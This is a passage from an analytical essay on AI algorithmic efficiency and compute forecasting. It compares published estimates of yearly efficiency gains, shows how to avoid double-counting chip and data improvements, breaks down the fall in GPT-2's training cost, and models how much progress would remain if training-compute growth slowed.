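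This matters a lot if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates why with a deliberately extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Real progress is unlikely to stop so abruptly, but a rate measured while compute was growing can overstate what better methods would achieve with fixed compute.

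### Progress at a fixed small size

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids much of this problem, because contestants must reach the same loss on the same data with a model of about 124 million parameters. Gundlach estimates that the winning entries now need roughly 30 times fewer FLOP than the starting recipe, which imitates GPT-2. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.6× a year over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026.

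The yearly rate depends on the choice to spread the gain over seven years. Contestants found these savings between 2024 and 2026, and a 30-fold gain over two years would be about 5.5× a year. Counting from 2019 makes sense if the starting recipe represents that year's methods and contestants mostly collected improvements that others had already made. But some entries use tricks that suit only this contest and would not help a larger model.

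Gundlach's earlier experiments give a rate very similar to the speedrun's, 1.58× a year at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, because from 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun 6.8×. Including a rough tenfold gain from better data and better use of it raises the speedrun's total to about 300×, or 2.2× a year.

Steven Byrnes reaches a lower figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3× for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5× for a group of small changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2× for others, such as Muon.

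Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware could explain 6× of this, better learning algorithms 5×, better engineering 2.5× and better data 8×. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. Better algorithms and data alone would give a gain of 40×, or about 1.7× a year.

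One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a few of the techniques in models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Gundlach replied that their study covers inventions only up to the first half of 2023. Byrnes's allowance of 3× for mixtures of experts also looks low compared with Tian and colleagues' sevenfold gain. But using 7× instead raises his yearly rate only from 1.3× to about 1.5×, which still supports his main point that improvements to the learning algorithm alone do not seem to explain a rate of 3× a year.

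### Catching up with a known capability

The highest estimates describe how quickly developers can match what another model has already done. Aaron Scher wrote *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

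The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted more fell about 60-fold a year. Allowing for other evidence, Scher expects a rate of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore match them with far less compute, even if methods had hardly improved. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that the result depended on them.

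The method is still fragile, as the individual lines fell by anything from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. A gap between two companies can look like a month of progress. The median is less sensitive to such cases, so 16× is the better summary of Scher's data.

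Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the benchmarks or they reason for longer, which takes more compute when people use them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale of ability and finds a similarly wide range when it compares pairs of models directly. According to the newsletter, these comparisons give about 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×, while the paper's main statistical method gives 6×.

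*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 to separate progress shared by the whole field from the skill of particular developers. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3× a year. Because the method allows some developers to be more efficient than others, it should remove part of the bias that Whitfill described.

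By this estimate, Microsoft used its compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Efficiency also differed 41-fold between the more and less efficient models from the same company. The least compute a major developer used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7× a year. This is much faster than shared progress because whichever company is best at making small models sets the minimum.

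In the same data, the best model at the end of the period took nearly 5,000 times as much compute to train as the best one at the beginning, and compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the leading models. Methods that help developers match an old score with a small model have contributed much less to new records.

### Why the estimates differ

Ho's own best guess in 2026, from the newsletter, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It counts all training compute, including the training that follows pretraining. The table compares it with the other estimates:

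| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures | Better data included? | Later training included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, since 2018 | 1.3× | Core algorithm after the transformer and Chinchilla | No | No |
| Gundlach, speedrun | 1.6× | Fixed loss and small model | No | No |
| The same, with data | 2.2× | GPT-2-level performance | Yes | No |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | AlexNet's accuracy | No | No |
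| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Gain over an LSTM as compute grows | No | No |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | Loss on fixed texts | Yes | No |
| Mertens and colleagues | just over 3× | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | Yes | Partly |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with a known score | Yes | Partly |
| Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× | Capability for all training compute | Yes | Yes |

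Including data raises the rate, as the two speedrun figures show, though researchers dispute how much of total progress comes from data. Including later training raises the rate further. The newsletter cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which learned to work through a problem before answering, gained about 10× on science and mathematics tests. That gain came from a single change of approach that can't be repeated every year. Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on later training, so estimates of its yearly contribution are mostly guesswork.

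The difference between leading and following matters most for the highest figures. A follower can train on a stronger model's outputs, copy published methods and aim for a result already shown to be possible. To measure progress at the frontier, researchers would need to know how much compute the old methods would take to match a new record. Nobody trains a model with the old methods to find out, because it would cost far more than the record-setting model did.

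At Ho's 10× a year, training efficiency would have improved roughly a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. Ho admits that the two models' designs don't look different enough for that and suspects that better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the improvement. The 10× figure may be reasonable for recent years, which include the arrival of reasoning models, but it is too high for the whole period.

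Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four published estimates into an efficiency gain of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. His main source covers the fall in compute needed to run a model, and the other three cover training. The average therefore mixes two different quantities, although it happens to be close to the standard estimate for training.

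### The falling price of use

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the score chosen. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year at three different levels of ability. Both sets of estimates are of the price of using a finished model, so they don't belong in a forecast of training compute.

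Training compute can rise while the price of using a model falls, as when a developer trains a small model past the Chinchilla point to make it cheaper to run. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, companies accept lower profits or developers distil large models into small ones. A 2025 study by Gundlach and others, which Byrnes and Tadepalli both cite, used open models to limit the effect of competition and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. It found that the efficiency of running models had improved by only about 3× a year.

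### Which rate to use

For a forecast in which training compute stops growing, 1.6× to 2.2× a year is the safest starting point, because those rates come from models of a fixed small size. They leave out later training, so actual progress could be faster. If compute keeps growing as it has, about 3× a year fits the record better, since it includes gains that appear only at larger scales. For estimating how soon a smaller developer could match today's best models, 10× a year or more is plausible, but applying that rate to the frontier would be a mistake.

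## Adding the gains together: how much runway efficiency buys

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked in *AI and Compute* how long developers could keep paying for more compute. They started from an OpenAI analysis in which the compute of the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year, and priced this trend at Google's rental rates. The largest model on the trend line would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, $3.5 billion by October 2022, and more than the annual GDP of the United States by June 2026.

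They then allowed for cheaper chips. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the June 2026 date moved five months later. If it doubled every two years, the date moved 11 months later. These delays are short because the need for compute was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate it grows ninefold in 11 months, so even a ninefold fall in price delayed the date by less than a year.

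Lohn and Musser projected that the supply of chips would run out before the money. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have postponed this by only a year.

Better algorithms could not sustain the trend either. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold, while the compute used to train the largest models rose 300,000-fold. By the runway formula, the 25-fold gain equalled 16 months of compute growth at that pace, but it took six years to achieve. Developers were also making such gains throughout the period, so past progress already included them. To make up for slower growth in compute, efficiency would have to improve faster than before.

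Growth in training compute slowed, but spending kept rising. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has been growing 5-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. On the old trend, the largest model of June 2026 would have taken about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 5,000 times the highest estimate for any model so far. The slower growth also makes efficiency more valuable, because a ninefold fall in price offsets 16 months of growth at 5× a year, compared with 11 months at the old pace.

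### Counting each gain once

Effective compute can grow because developers spend more, because a dollar buys more operations, or because better methods need fewer operations. A forecast should multiply one yearly rate for each:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in efficiency

With rates of 3.5, 1.49 and 3, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. The first two rates together make up the fivefold growth in training compute. Adding another 49% a year for better chips to that fivefold rate counts that improvement twice, which makes a forecast seven times too high after five years.

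Other gains are just as easy to count twice:

| Gain | Rate that already includes it |
|---|---|
| Better chips | Growth in training compute |
| Longer training runs | Growth in training compute |
| Shorter number formats | Growth in training compute, because a FLOP counts as one whatever its length |
| Better architectures, optimisers and data | Yearly efficiency rate |
| Distillation and AI-written training text | Yearly efficiency rate, in part |

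The last row applies because researchers usually leave out the compute of the larger model that taught a small one or wrote its training text, as Epoch AI explains in its newsletter. The omission raises the measured yearly rate, so multiplying that rate by a separate gain from distillation would count the larger model's contribution twice.

### Where the fall in GPT-2's cost went

The cost of training GPT-2 shows how to split a total into its parts. Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, calculates that OpenAI's 2019 run took 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or $43,000. In July 2024 he reproduced the model for $672, using one machine with eight H100s for 24 hours, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). Gundlach, who puts the original cost at up to $50,000, divides up the fall in four steps:

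1. **Total.** $50,000 ÷ $672 is a factor of 74.
2. **Chips.** A TPU v3 device did 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $8 an hour, and an H100 does 1.98 × 10¹⁵ for $3.44. That is 11 times as many operations per dollar.
3. **Data.** The 2024 run needed about 3 times fewer FLOP, because it used better text and avoided repeated passes over a small dataset.
4. **Remainder.** 74 ÷ (11 × 3) leaves about 2.25, which he attributes to software that keeps the chips busier.

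The remainder depends heavily on the inputs. Starting from $43,000 lowers it to 1.9. The chip factor also looks too high, because it uses the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the 2024 run used 16-bit arithmetic, as was usual then, the chip was half as fast and the remainder doubles.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, either. Gundlach assumes 10 passes and rejects 20 because, with his chip factor, they would push the remainder below 1, as if software had become worse. With the 16-bit speed, 20 passes give a sensible answer:

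| Assumptions | Total | Chips | Fewer FLOP | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's | 74 | 11 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Original cost of $43,000 | 64 | 11 | 3 | 1.9 |
| The same, with 16-bit chip speed | 64 | 5.5 | 3 | 3.9 |
| The same, with 20 passes over the text | 64 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.9 |

Chip utilisation gives a rough check on the number of passes. With ten passes, OpenAI would have used about 12% of its chips' peak speed, and with 20 passes, about 24%. GPT-3's training reached about 20% a year later, so 20 passes is at least as plausible as ten. A remainder of 2 to 4 covers most of the reasonable cases.

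The cost fell 64-fold in about five years, or 2.3-fold a year. Without the contribution of better chips, it fell only 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, which is the figure that belongs in the efficiency term of the equation above. A forecaster who used the full 2.3 and then added better chips would again count the gains from chips twice.

Karpathy's nanochat run of January 2026 cost $73 and, like the 2024 run, used eight H100s. Rent had fallen only from about $3.50 to $3 per chip hour, so nearly all of the saving came from an eightfold cut in chip hours. The cut works out to about fourfold a year, although the two runs aimed at different tests. He took most of the improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, so part of this rapid gain came from collecting what others had already found.

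### How much of the pace survives

Suppose training compute stops growing. Until then, effective compute grew by a factor of 5 × e a year, where e is the yearly gain in efficiency. Afterwards it grows only by e. If compute continues to grow at some lower rate c, the share of the earlier pace that remains is

share = ln(c × e) ÷ ln(5 × e)

With no growth in compute, c is 1. For a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the share is 1.10 ÷ 2.71, or 41%. The runway formula with a growth rate of 5 would give 68%, which is too high because better methods also contributed to the earlier pace.

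| Growth in training compute | Efficiency 1.6× a year | Efficiency 3× a year | Efficiency 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 41% | 59% |
| 1.37× a year (flat spending, better chips) | 38% | 52% | 67% |
| 2.5× a year | 67% | 74% | 82% |

The efficiency rates come from the previous section, and the rate of 10× a year is probably too high for the frontier. If chips improved by 1.49× a year instead of 1.37×, the figures for flat spending would rise by two to four percentage points.

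In the worst case, with compute fixed and efficiency improving at the lowest rate, a year would bring less than three months of progress at the old pace. At the middle rate, it would bring almost five months. To keep the old pace without more compute, developers would have to raise the yearly efficiency gain from 1.6× to 8×, from 3× to 15×, or from 10× to 50×, depending on the current rate.

### Gains that need more compute

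The table treats efficiency as independent of compute, which is probably too optimistic. Forethought points out that in the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms bring a 21,400-fold gain when compute grows as it did in reality, but the same algorithms bring only a 155-fold gain when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Forethought spreads both totals over 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of about 7 months for the larger total and 13 months for the 155-fold gain at fixed compute. Gundlach spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which makes its doubling time 18 months. Whichever period is used for both, the gain at fixed compute amounts to about half as many doublings as the larger total.

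If half of a threefold yearly gain depends in this way on how fast compute grows, the shares of the earlier pace in the table's middle column fall from 41% to 20% with fixed compute, from 52% to 36% with flat spending, and from 74% to 66% if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Stopping compute growth completely would therefore slow progress much more than the table suggests, while a moderate slowdown in compute growth would slow it only slightly more.

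Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer, and developers can't count on another such switch. But Forethought also argues that each increase in scale may make new methods worthwhile, so progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP may be a poor guide to what researchers could find if compute stopped growing at 10²⁷ FLOP. Reinforcement learning, for example, works only when a model is already good enough to succeed sometimes.

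The rate of efficiency gains affects how long a legal limit on training runs would stay effective. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the draft, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would have at the start. At 1.6-fold a year, the multiple would be only about 10, so the cap would stay effective for far longer.

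Finding better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Karpathy ran into this even at the size of GPT-2, when an optimiser setting from a smaller model didn't suit the larger one. If compute stopped growing, researchers could still run experiments on today's chips, but they could no longer test methods at scales nobody has reached yet.

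Some researchers doubt that this would hold progress back much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, concludes that there is a good chance that automated research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. No developer has yet had to go years without new chips, so both sides are extrapolating.

### Cheaper training and higher spending

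Leading developers have increased their spending on compute, even though efficiency gains could have reduced it. At the rates above, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about 4.5-fold a year, so a developer could build last year's model for less than a quarter of the price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's quarterly computing bill had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

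Economists call it a rebound when a resource gets cheaper and people use more of it as a result. With a more efficient method, each dollar of compute produces a better model, which may attract more customers and justify a larger budget. The spending figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because competition and easy funding would also have raised budgets.

Expected efficiency gains may also attract investment. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said in a talk that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a key part of the case for the industry's record investment, according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. In RSI, AI systems help to build better versions of themselves.

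Whether a rebound adds runway depends on which limit developers have reached. If they lack money, efficiency can help them raise more, and compute may grow faster than the table assumes. If they lack chips, memory or electricity, extra money mostly raises prices until suppliers catch up, as it did in the memory shortage of 2026. Efficiency seems unlikely to remove the limit in either case, since developers tend to use what they save.

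### AI systems doing the research

All the efficiency rates in the table come from years when people did most of the research, and AI systems could raise them. If compute stopped growing entirely, research would have to go 4.4 times as fast to make up for it at the lowest efficiency rate, 2.5 times as fast at the middle rate and 1.7 times as fast at the highest. These speed-ups are the reciprocals of the shares in the first row.

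Google DeepMind has published the most direct evidence so far, but its statements are mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant acceleration in AI research as a whole, and finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. At the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

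Both statements can be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but AI help with coding and debugging could speed up releases without making the underlying research much faster. According to The News International, AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, yet around 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people. If coding took 30% of researchers' time and AI made it five times as fast, research would go only about 1.3 times as fast.

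The October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's comments because it set out to assess acceleration, whereas he was speaking generally in an interview. Google also plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so its executives have reason to emphasise what that money might achieve. But the report covers work up to early autumn, and automation is rising fast. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September.

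Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a July 2025 CSET workshop in *When AI Builds AI* and note that some observers expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as one more software tool.

Much of the argument depends on a number called the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies more AI research effort than the next doubling requires, so progress can accelerate without new chips. If r is below 1, this feedback fades out.

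Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Ho argues in its newsletter that understating the rate of past progress biases these estimates downwards, while crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs biases them upwards. He leans towards thinking that limited compute would hold the process back, but sees about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. That would equal more than four years of progress at the 15-fold pace, so even a small chance of it widens the range of forecasts.

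### When compute growth is likely to slow

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They prefer to expand in steps, sell the resulting products and then decide whether to continue. Each step takes longer than the last because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
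|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. When Epoch AI made this forecast, OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035, which implies average growth of only 1.5-fold a year. If chips also get 1.37 to 1.49 times better per dollar each year, the stock's total computing power would grow a little over twofold a year.

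Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times could grow more slowly. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a typical project of that size took up to two years. OpenAI's spending was still growing threefold as of November 2026, so the slowdown in investment had not yet begun there. After growth in its total compute slows, a developer can also keep training compute growing for a year or two by giving a larger share of its chips to training, though this leaves fewer for experiments.

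Growth in chip sales has already slowed to the 2.5-fold yearly rate used in the scenario table, though a single supplier can grow much faster for a while. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and its 90% interval for when they reach the nine-month limit is 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

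The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that from about 2029, funding can't keep growing at its current pace unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If that growth slows, repeating this decade's growth in compute would take until about 2050.

Chip production seems less likely to stop the trend by itself before 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip supply would allow a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by that year, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If the largest training run grew 5× a year from today's level, it would reach about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030, just under the central estimate. At 2.5× a year, it would reach only 4 × 10²⁸, well below the range.

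These forecasts differ on dates, but most of them imply a slowdown rather than a stop, so the 2.5× row of the scenario table is the most useful one for the years around 2030. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, five years in that row would bring as much progress as 3.7 years at the earlier pace, or 3.3 years if half of the gain depends on growing compute. Developers would end up 15 to 21 months behind the old trend, compared with about three to four years behind if compute stayed fixed.
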